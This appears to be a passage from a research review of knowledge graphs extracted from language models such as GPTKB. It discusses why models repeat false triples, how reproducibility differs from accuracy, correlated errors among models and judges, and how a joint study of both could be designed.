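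The missing experiment would take fairly little work, since the Babylon extractions already exist. Hand-checking 200 triples that appeared in only one run and 200 that appeared in all ten would estimate each group's accuracy to within about 7 percentage points. Checkers would also need to record each entity's popularity, so that they could compare the two groups among similarly popular entities. The errors among the 200 triples from all ten runs would give the first direct estimate of how many repeated errors a consistency filter leaves behind.

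## Why do models repeat the same false statements?

A false triple that changes from run to run is usually a guess, but if the same one recurs, something must be pushing the model towards that answer. Nobody has traced the repeated errors in an extracted graph to their causes. Research on language models suggests several possible causes, some with much better evidence than others.

### Guesses about rare facts

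In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Asking repeatedly exposes scattered errors like these, because at most one of three different dates can be right.

A birthday is an arbitrary fact, in the sense that nothing else about a person reveals it. A model that has not read the date cannot tell it from the 364 others. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound by linking the writing of true statements to the easier task of recognizing them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random errors, and the model "accepts" a statement if it gives it more than a certain probability. If it misclassifies a share *e* of the statements, then

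error rate when writing ≥ 2*e* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*,

where |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays missing from the training text, the model can only classify by chance, so *e* is close to one half and nearly every date it writes is wrong.

To estimate how many facts are missing, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's. If many of the items in a sample occur only once, there are probably many more that the sample missed altogether. Let *s* be the number of facts that occur exactly once in the training text, divided by the number of training examples *N*. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

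error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

where |*E*| is now the number of wrong answers per question. If *s* is 20 percent, *N* is 100 million and there are 364 wrong dates per person, the bound is 18 percent minus *δ*. The facts that occur once are a gauge of what is missing, and the model need not get those particular facts wrong.

The bound limits how few errors a model can make, but calibration also affects how much those errors vary. Suppose a model gave 1 January, with certainty, as the birthday of everyone it had no information about. It would be right about one time in 365, so it would be very poorly calibrated. A well-calibrated model has to spread its guesses across dates, and if it spreads them evenly, a wrong date has only one chance in 365 of recurring in the next run.

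This result applies to base models, which have learned only to predict text. A model can avoid such errors by answering "I don't know", but it then loses calibration. The bound also assumes that people ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it. A crawl queries each entity once, however obscure, so a larger share of its queries probably involve missing facts. Hu and colleagues doubt that larger models alone will solve the problem, because they expect the long tail to move further out without disappearing.

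A limitation in how a model processes text can make it wrong in every run, even though the wrong answer varies. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3. Counting the letters is hard for the model because it receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE", not as letters. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spells the word out before answering and gets the correct answer of 1.

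### Errors in the training text and facts that have expired

If many texts repeat a falsehood, a model that predicts text well will repeat it too. Someone who asks about the Great Wall of China may be told that it is visible from the Moon, and asking again will not correct the error. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which models reproduced errors from their training text. One is TruthfulQA, a 2022 test by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans of questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. Larger models of that time tended to do worse on it than smaller ones. Later training has reduced some of these errors, especially well-known misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It probably does less to remove a wrong date that a dozen websites have copied from one another, because nobody thinks to correct it.

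Models repeat expired facts, like the reign of Elizabeth II in the earlier example, for a simpler reason. Their training text ends before the facts change. GPT-4.1's training text ends on 1 June 2024, and Ghosh and colleagues saw the effect in GPTKB v1.5. The graph contains 232 dates of death in 2024, and the number per month drops sharply towards June. The drop directly shows only that later facts are missing. But if all the training text gives the same name for an officeholder who died that autumn, it is safe to infer that the model would return that name in every run.

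### Better-known substitutes

GPTKB v1.5 wrongly lists William McKinley, who was US president from 1897 to 1901, as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district. Texts about Ohio and Congress probably mention him far more often than they mention most of the state's other representatives, so the model may have learned to associate him strongly with both. If so, it would probably name him again.

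This explanation is conjecture. It fits the many other wrong objects that are related to the right one, but Ghosh and colleagues did not test why the model produced them, and they had only one run. In another run, the model might have produced a different Ohio politician, which would make the error scattered.

A model is more likely to repeat a false statement when two entities share a name. Without the descriptions that GPTKB 2.0 adds to its prompts, every run that reached the name would give the model the same ambiguous prompt, and the model would probably describe the more famous entity each time.

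### How a guess becomes fixed

A model's settings and later training can make it repeat one wrong answer instead of giving different ones. Suppose a model gives 1 January a probability of 3 percent as someone's birthday and every other date a lower probability. At a temperature of 1, it will rarely give the same wrong date twice. At a temperature of 0, it will always give 1 January, although it has no more information about the birthday.

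For a single request, this follows from the definition of temperature, apart from the effect of rounding. How much temperature matters for whole graphs is less clear. In the Babylon experiments, the entities from runs at a temperature of 1 overlapped about as much as those from runs at zero, but the experiments did not measure how often the same false triples recurred.

Training after the base stage may have a larger effect. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed answers that 53 graduate students collected from OpenAI models. The students wrote their own prompts and asked each question 50 times at a temperature of 1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time in 77 percent of cases. In 48 percent of those cases, the answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more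 accurate overall but less consistent.

GPT-4.1 gave every student who asked a confident wrong answer on 28 percent of the questions. These errors persisted across changes in wording and random sampling. They are relevant to GPTKB v1.5, which was extracted from the same model. Ding suggests that training on human feedback may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be correct, but does not identify the cause.

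The 28 percent figure is not an estimate for extracted triples. Only two or three students asked most questions, and some of the official answers may be wrong. Option order also mattered. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in only 56 percent of cases. On mathematics problems with a thousand possible answers, confident wrong answers were often spread across several numbers. Extracted triples may be more like these problems than like GPQA, because their objects are not chosen from a list.

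### Rewards for answering

Kalai and colleagues argue that tests encourage models to guess. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right is worth 0.05 points more on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining, and the other gives partial credit. If developers choose and train models to do well on such tests, the models will learn to guess when they should say they don't know.

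They propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 90 percent, a mistake costs nine points, so it pays to answer only when one is more than 90 percent sure.

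The GPTKB prompt suggests how many facts to give, which can create similar pressure. In the test with missing spouses, GPT-4.1 gave a wrong name six times as often as it gave no name. However, Ghosh and colleagues did not vary the prompt, so the test cannot show how much of this was due to pressure to answer.

Pressure to answer explains why a model guesses, but it doesn't explain why the model would repeat the same guess. The errors will vary between runs if the model's probabilities are spread over many answers, and they will repeat if one wrong answer is much more probable than the rest. Nobody has tested how many of those wrong spouses would reappear in a second run.

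### Wrong answers despite the right information

A model can also confidently give a wrong answer to a question it would answer correctly with a different prompt. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, started with trivia questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. They then put a short text before each question. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, a student called Bob is taking a hard test and only needs to pass.

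Some of the answers became wrong. A filter that discards answers below the confidence level that best separated right from wrong would have kept between 10 and 40 percent of these wrong answers. Methods that sample several answers missed more of these errors than methods that use the model's probabilities did.

The confident errors also tended to occur on the same questions in both versions. For Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset, the Jaccard similarity between the two sets of affected questions was 27 percent, compared with under 4 percent for random sets of wrong answers of the same size. This suggests a systematic cause, although the wrong answers to a shared question could differ between versions. All the models were small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and are now old.

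*HACK* (2025) separates cases in which a model is certain of a wrong answer despite having the right one from cases in which it lacks the right one. If the model has the right answer, a differently worded prompt might reveal the error during extraction, so the false statement would pass a test of reproducibility but fail a test of robustness. If the model lacks the right answer, rewording the prompt can at best make the model less certain.

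Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, changed the prompt in a more controlled way, testing 38 models on 60 graduate microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer. In half of the versions, Akimitsu added an unnecessary passage that looked relevant but did not change the correct answer. Each model answered every version five times at temperature zero.

| | Correct answers | Consistency over five runs |
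|---|---|---|
| No explanation requested, original problem | 55.2% | 0.860 |
| No explanation requested, misleading passage added | 43.6% | 0.867 |
| Explanation requested, original problem | 62.2% | 0.878 |
| Explanation requested, misleading passage added | 49.1% | 0.869 |

The consistency score is 1 if the answer never changes and falls by 0.2 with each change. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average but had almost no effect on this score. Someone who saw only the five answers could not have told that they had become less reliable.

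The average obscures a small difference between types of model. Consistency fell by about 0.015 in the 17 models that reason before answering by default, and rose by about 0.017 in the five that have no reasoning mode. Akimitsu concludes that models without a reasoning mode tend to repeat one wrong answer, while those that reason by default vary their answers. That is plausible, but the score includes both right and wrong answers, so it does not isolate repeated errors, and five models is a very small sample.

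Although these were problems to work out rather than facts to recall, extraction prompts can also contain misleading cues. For example, if GPTKB 2.0 wrongly described an Austrian painter as a "Linz-born artist", the request for facts about the painter would include that description, and the model might well return Linz as the birthplace.

### How a crawl spreads an error

In a crawl, unlike in a list of separate questions, a wrong answer can become the subject of the next question. If a model invents a colleague for a fictional police officer, the program that sorts names checks whether the colleague's name looks like a named entity, not whether anyone of that name exists. The crawl then requests facts about the colleague. Unless the model returns an empty list, the invented colleague gets an entry with a class, a job and perhaps further colleagues.

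The numbered K.I.T.T. officers in the first GPTKB probably result from this. Hu and colleagues also found entries such as "Agent 71" and "Agent 72", which the model produced by repeatedly adding wrong numbers to real names. Web searches confirmed people more often than fictional characters.

The potential for growth depends on how many new inventions each one produces. Suppose that an invented entity leads, on average, to *m* further invented entities with entries of their own. The expected total, including the first, is

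1 + *m* + *m*² + … = 1/(1 − *m*), if *m* is less than 1.

One invented entity leads to an average total of two, counting itself, if *m* is 0.5, and ten if *m* is 0.9. At the first GPTKB's average of 35 triples per entity, those ten would add 350 triples. If *m* is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit, and the crawl may continue until someone stops it. Nobody has measured *m*, but the small crawls that were still producing longer and longer names after 96 hours behaved as if it had reached 1.

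The additions also make the graph look better connected. An invented officer might have links to a real television series, a real city and the officers numbered before and after. The links between numbered officers could even point in both directions, which is one test of internal consistency. Most marriages in GPTKB fail that test because they are recorded in only one direction. A program that ranks entities by their number of links would then rank the invented officer above a real person with fewer links.

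When the wrong object is a real entity, the error does not spread in this way. McKinley's entry can be accurate even though a false triple leads to it. The false link still affects any query that uses it, such as a search for everyone who has represented the 7th district.

### Asking the model to check its own work

Asking the model whether each extracted triple is true can help, because recognizing an error is sometimes easier than avoiding it. In tests by Tan and colleagues, a model's judgment of its own answers detected repeated errors better than counting repetitions did. But the check uses the same parameters as the extraction, so if a strong association made the model name McKinley, it may also make the model judge that answer true.

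Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured how often a model agrees with its own output when it evaluates it. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the correct answer, and then answers the question itself. In another, it gives an example of a concept and then judges whether the example is valid. They ran 12 such tests on ten models and scored agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.89 on the example test but 0.40 on the "none of the above" test.

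They then compared these scores with how often each model reproduced medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. Models that gave more consistent answers also reproduced more of the mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on a medical exam. In their statistical model, moving from chance to perfect agreement roughly triples the odds of reproducing a mistake.

The correlation appears across only ten models and disappears within each one, so a model's consistency on a topic did not predict its mistakes on that topic. The study also covers concepts such as triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, and excludes one-off facts. It still weakens the case for trusting a graph on the grounds that the model that generated it also approved it, but it gives no reason to prefer inconsistent models.

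### Errors that models share

A second model has different parameters, so checking against it should expose some errors that the first one repeats, but fewer if the two tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

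Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In the first set, the statistical model of Kim and colleagues implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer to about 74 percent of the questions they both got wrong.

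Random choice is a lenient baseline because models are more likely to pick some wrong options than others. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions, using a stricter baseline that kept each model's own distribution of wrong answers.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
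| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

The excess is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. All four models got the same six questions wrong. With so few questions, a few wrong official answers could explain much of the overlap, and Ding presents the comparison as exploratory.

Choosing a model from another family helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims. If two models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

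*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Some of the overlap between the false claims that two models accept would occur by chance, and the rest is due to correlation between their judgments. In one set of tests that read these judgments from the models' internal numbers, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another way of reading the judgments, the share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

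For a graph, the important figure is the share of the first model's errors that the second model would accept. If each model accepts 20 percent of false claims, dividing the formula by *p*₁ gives this share as 0.2 + 0.8*ρ*. Out of 250 false triples, the second model would accept 50 if the errors were independent, 102 if their correlation were 0.26, and 122 if it were 0.36. These numbers are illustrative because Gorbett and colleagues studied fixed claims. They note that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output.

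Asking models about both a statement and its opposite exposes some of their shared errors. If two models each accept that 61 is less than 72 and also that it is more than 72, both have clearly made a mistake, even without an answer key. But if both accept only the false statement, this check misses the error. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, such contradictions revealed between 30 and 78 percent of the shared errors in the models' written answers. A triple such as McKinley's has no single opposite, so this check would be harder to apply to a graph.

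Adding more models does not remove the problem either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the items, about 5 percent, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The judges shared a tendency to label items as contradictions when they were not. This matters for evaluating graphs because judges such as the one in BeQu use a similar label.

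### Checking against outside text

The best reply to these concerns is that the judges in the main evaluations of extracted graphs rely on text from the web, not on their own knowledge. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate weaker models when they grade answers against their own, because they accept wrong answers that they share with those models. A judge that follows the retrieved text does not grade against its own answers, so even if Llama also associated McKinley with the 7th district, a page naming the current representative should still lead it to reject the triple.

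Checking statements against outside text works especially well for catching expired facts, if the text is recent. It also works for catching guesses, since few websites are likely to contain the same invented birthday. It is less reliable when the judge misreads the text. The nine judges shared errors, which suggests that another judge will often misread the text the same way.

The main limit of the GPTKB check is that it can confirm falsehoods the model learned from the web. It searches for the subject and object together, so a popular myth will lead it to pages that repeat the myth. The judge can then correctly label the triple as supported by the text, which counts towards the graph's accuracy. Some of those pages may be the ones the model learned the myth from, in which case they add no independent evidence.

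Extracted graphs could make this worse. Hu and colleagues put GPTKB on a public website, where search engines may index its false triples and future models may be trained on them, although no study has yet shown this happening. To catch an error that has spread this way, a checker needs a source not derived from the same text, such as a birth register for a date of birth or a new measurement of a river's length.

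## How do published evaluations keep reproducibility and correctness apart?

Five published evaluations of extracted triples together test both truth and stability, but none records both how often a given triple recurs and whether it is true.

| Evaluation | Test of truth | Test of consistency | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues on GPTKB v1.1 | 1,000 triples and 1,000 entities, against web snippets | 100 identical requests about one entity; duplicates and one-sided relations | Precision is the biggest challenge |
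| Ghosh and colleagues on GPTKB v1.5 | 100 triples and 100 entities from each layer, against web snippets | Duplicates, one-sided relations and mismatched types in one graph | Accuracy holds up for obscure entities, but inconsistency is a major problem |
| Giordano and Razniewski on repeated small extractions | None | Ten identical runs on each of three topics; changes of seed, temperature, language and model | The method captures a model's "core knowledge" |
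| Giordano and Razniewski on BeQu | Precision and recall of 20 models, against fixed texts | Spread of the scores over five runs | No model has both high precision and high recall |
| Giordano and colleagues on GPTKB Studio | None for triples; a check of how well the tool tells entities apart | Size of the graphs over three runs on two topics | The tool quickly builds graphs with well-separated entities |

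Hu and colleagues came closest to measuring reproducibility and correctness on the same triples when they sent GPT-4o-mini the same request about Vannevar Bush 100 times. The 52 shorter answers contained 79 distinct triples. At the pace that Marchesin and colleagues assume, one person could have checked all 79 in a little over half an hour and then compared the accuracy of the common and rare triples. Hu and colleagues noticed that Bush's published entry gets the number of his children wrong by one, but they don't report how many of the 100 answers repeat the mistake. Comparing triples about one famous engineer would not have settled how repetition relates to truth in general, but it would have been the first direct evidence from an extracted graph.

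The evaluations are also hard to compare because they use the word "consistency" in different senses. Hu and colleagues use it for repeated answers, duplicate entries on the Elbe, and marriages recorded for only one spouse. Ghosh and colleagues use it for relations within a single graph, but also for accuracy that stays level across the layers of the crawl. Giordano and colleagues write that an extraction stopped early "still yields a consistent knowledge base", meaning that the program finishes sorting out the names it has already collected. None of these uses implies that the triples are true.

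### Separate questions

Giordano and Razniewski write in their limitations section that they intentionally did not investigate how many of the facts in their three graphs are true. This was reasonable, because they wanted to find out whether an extraction ends, whether repeated runs give similar results and whether the results stay similar under different settings, and none of this requires outside evidence. They were also aware that consistent answers can be wrong, since they cite Zheng and colleagues on this problem.

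Ghosh and colleagues treat accuracy and consistency as separate research questions. They measure accuracy by comparing sampled triples with web text, and consistency by comparing triples with one another. About three-quarters of the sampled triples passed the web check, but most marriages appear in only one direction, a difference that a single quality score would have hidden.

For GPTKB Studio, Giordano and colleagues warn that validating triples requires "additional external evidence". The accuracy figures they report are for disambiguation, the step that determines which names refer to the same thing. One author judged 541 items, such as merged names and pairs of similar entities, without seeing the program's output or which model had produced it. A typical error was merging the German word for "sun god" into the entry for Shamash, a particular Babylonian god. Even if every such decision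 were correct, the graph's statements about Shamash could all still be false.

### Conclusions that go further than the measurements

Giordano and Razniewski say they left out factual truth partly because Hu and colleagues had already investigated it. But Hu and colleagues checked a general crawl of GPT-4o-mini that stopped after ten layers, while Giordano and Razniewski built their small graphs from GPT-4.1-mini, kept each to one topic and continued until there were no more entities to process. Precision varies so much between models and subjects that the earlier figure can't be used as an estimate for the Babylon graph, whose accuracy remains unmeasured. Giordano and Razniewski don't apply that figure to their own graphs, so they may only have meant that the earlier paper shows how to measure accuracy.

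In the later evaluation of GPTKB Studio, Giordano and colleagues cite BeQu and the study of repeated extractions as having evaluated the accuracy of extracted content. The citation is right about BeQu, but the other study contains no test of accuracy. This is probably a slip, since Giordano and Razniewski wrote all three papers, the last of them with Hu. Still, a reader who relies only on the citation would believe that someone had checked the Babylon graph for accuracy.

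Giordano and Razniewski tried ten different seeds on one topic with one model, and every run finished. They state, without giving an argument, that their results on reproducibility and robustness generalize. Hu and colleagues cite the study as empirical confirmation that the seed doesn't matter in this kind of extraction, and use this to defend starting GPTKB 2.0 from Vannevar Bush. They also argue, more convincingly, that general knowledge is so densely connected that a crawl soon reaches hubs such as New York from almost anywhere. But neither the study nor this argument shows that two large crawls from different seeds would contain the same triples if both stopped early.

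The March 2026 study of repeated extractions concludes in its abstract that the method "can reliably surface core knowledge". The words "reliably" and "knowledge" will suggest to most readers that the triples are true. On the most charitable reading, "knowledge" means whatever the model presents as fact, which fits the aim of *Epistemic Twins* to record a model's beliefs as well as its knowledge. "Reliably" then means "repeatably", and "core" means the part that recurs across runs.

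On this reading, the conclusion is only about stability, and it may be true by definition. If the core is defined as whatever recurs, the method will always produce it repeatedly. The claim therefore requires a way to identify what is central that doesn't depend on recurrence. The number of statements an entity has in Wikidata is one such measure, and the study found that entities with more statements recurred more often. A stronger test would list the central facts about Babylon in advance and measure how many of them each run recovers, much as BeQu measures recall.

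Giordano and Razniewski also describe the extracted knowledge as "consistent but variably expressed". But wording explains only a small part of the difference between their runs, so the description may fit the model better than it fits the graphs. The two runs that asked about the Celestial Bull returned the same seven triples. The model might have returned them in the other eight runs too if the crawl had reached the Bull, but nobody tested this.

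### Level accuracy and internal consistency

In the audit of GPTKB v1.5, accuracy did not fall noticeably from one layer of the crawl to the next. Ghosh and colleagues take this as a strong indication that GPT-4.1 has an "internally consistent knowledge base" extending far into the long tail. But accuracy can stay constant across layers even if every entry contradicts itself. Suppose every entry has four triples about a person, giving the correct occupation, nationality and birthplace, plus a wrong birthplace. Every layer would then be 75 percent accurate.

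The sample was very unlikely to reveal a contradiction anyway. GPTKB v1.5 has about 16 triples per entity, so if a layer contains ten million triples, two random ones have about 15 chances in ten million of sharing a subject. A sample of 100 triples contains 4,950 pairs, and the probability that any pair shares a subject is less than 1 percent. The judge also checked each triple only against web text, not against other triples.

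Ghosh and colleagues probably meant "consistent" in the everyday sense of "even", and the data broadly support that reading. "Similarly accurate across layers" would have been clearer. The next part of the paper is about logical consistency, and the authors later report "significant logical inconsistencies" when discussing their findings, so they did not overlook the problem.

Their test with 100 marriages makes the opposite inference, from inconsistency to error. When GPT-4.1's new answer differed from the spouse in the graph, Ghosh and colleagues counted the new answer as a hallucination. They mention no outside check of these answers, and in some cases the marriage already in the graph could be the false one. Most of the new answers were probably wrong, but finding the exact number would require looking up the marriages.

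BeQu lists among its main findings that "Model behaviour is stable", because the scores varied little over five runs. BeQu's purpose is to rank models, which depends on stable scores, but the triples behind those scores can still change. *A Framework for Assessing LLM Consistency in Knowledge Engineering* repeats published studies and finds the same pattern on a larger scale. Behaviour was consistent with the originals in 81.4 percent of cases, although individual outputs varied. Repeating a study tests whether its findings recur, but an error in the original method could recur as well.

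### Measuring both on the same triples

A joint study would repeat an extraction, count how many runs contain each triple, and check a random sample of triples from each level of recurrence. Giordano and Razniewski have already done the first two steps. Their published counts for Babylon can be sorted into five groups:

| Runs containing the triple | Distinct triples | Share of all distinct triples | Share of an average run |
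|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,461 | 61% | 28% |
| 2 | 8,121 | 15% | 14% |
| 3 to 5 | 7,861 | 15% | 25% |
| 6 to 9 | 3,717 | 7% | 23% |
| 10 | 1,160 | 2% | 10% |

These counts require identical wording, so a fact that the model phrases in two ways falls into lower groups than it should. The identifiers in GPTKB 2.0 would help, because they attach several names to one entity. But each run assigns its own identifiers, so a program would also have to match entities between runs, for example by comparing their names and descriptions. Matching introduces errors. When Hu and colleagues checked 100 cases in which GPTKB 2.0 had merged different names, 9 were wrong. A wrong merge can make two different statements look like one that recurs. Numbers and dates need to be put in the same format and then compared exactly, because birth years of 1970 and 1977 conflict even if the triples look similar.

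The count should also allow for entities that some runs never reached. The seven triples about the Celestial Bull belong in the second group when all ten runs are counted, but they appeared in every run where the model was queried about it. Reporting both counts would separate the stability of the crawl from the stability of the model's answers.

To estimate a precision of *p* to within *d* either way, with 95 percent confidence, a checker needs

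*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

triples. If *p* is 0.75 and *d* is 0.05, *n* is 288.1, so each group needs 289 triples, or 1,445 for all five. At 70 seconds for each triple and its entity, this would take one person about 28 hours. The true precision of each group is unknown beforehand, and the number needed rises to 385 if it is 50 percent. The group of triples that appeared in all ten runs is so small that 231 would be enough at 75 percent.

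Comparing groups takes more work than estimating each one separately. With 289 triples in each of two groups, the difference between their precisions has a margin of error of about 7 points. Reducing this to 5 points takes 577 triples per group. If the budget is limited, it makes sense to concentrate on the triples found in only one run and those found in all ten, because any difference should be largest between these groups.

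The checkers should not know how many runs contained a triple, because they might judge frequent triples more leniently. They should compare each triple with evidence from outside the model and mark it as undecided if the evidence doesn't settle it. Hu and colleagues, Ghosh and colleagues and the BeQu team have all checked triples against outside text, but none sampled triples based on how many runs contained them.

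The results should give each group's precision next to the overall overlap between runs. Suppose, for illustration, that the five groups in the table had precisions of 50, 65, 75, 85 and 90 percent. An average run would be about 70 percent accurate, but a graph that pooled all ten runs would be only 59 percent accurate, because triples that appear in only one run make up a much larger share of the pool. Anyone reporting a single accuracy figure would have to specify which graph it describes.

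Nonexistent entities would make a useful control. Giordano and Razniewski have already written 100 suitable names for BeQu, including the Gulf of Varennes and the Helios Prize for Digital Arts, but they report no repeated runs for them. A joint study would ask the model directly about every name in each run. Any claims a model generates about the Gulf of Varennes are invented, so researchers could measure what share of them recurs without having to check them. Mistakes about real people may recur more or less often, so this control can't replace the sample. The list also needs updating, because it includes the iPhone 19 Pro, which may one day exist.

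A first version of the study could use existing data, with no new extraction. Giordano and Razniewski have released 1.98 million extracted triples and 387,732 judgments from BeQu. According to their counts, about 1.2 million of the triples come from the five runs of the main comparison, in which the judge checked 1,000 triples per run for precision, or 5,000 for each of the 20 models. For each judged triple, a program could count how many of the other four runs contain it, and then calculate precision for each count. The study would cover only entities with a Wikipedia article and direct requests rather than a crawl, so the Babylon graph would still need its own check.
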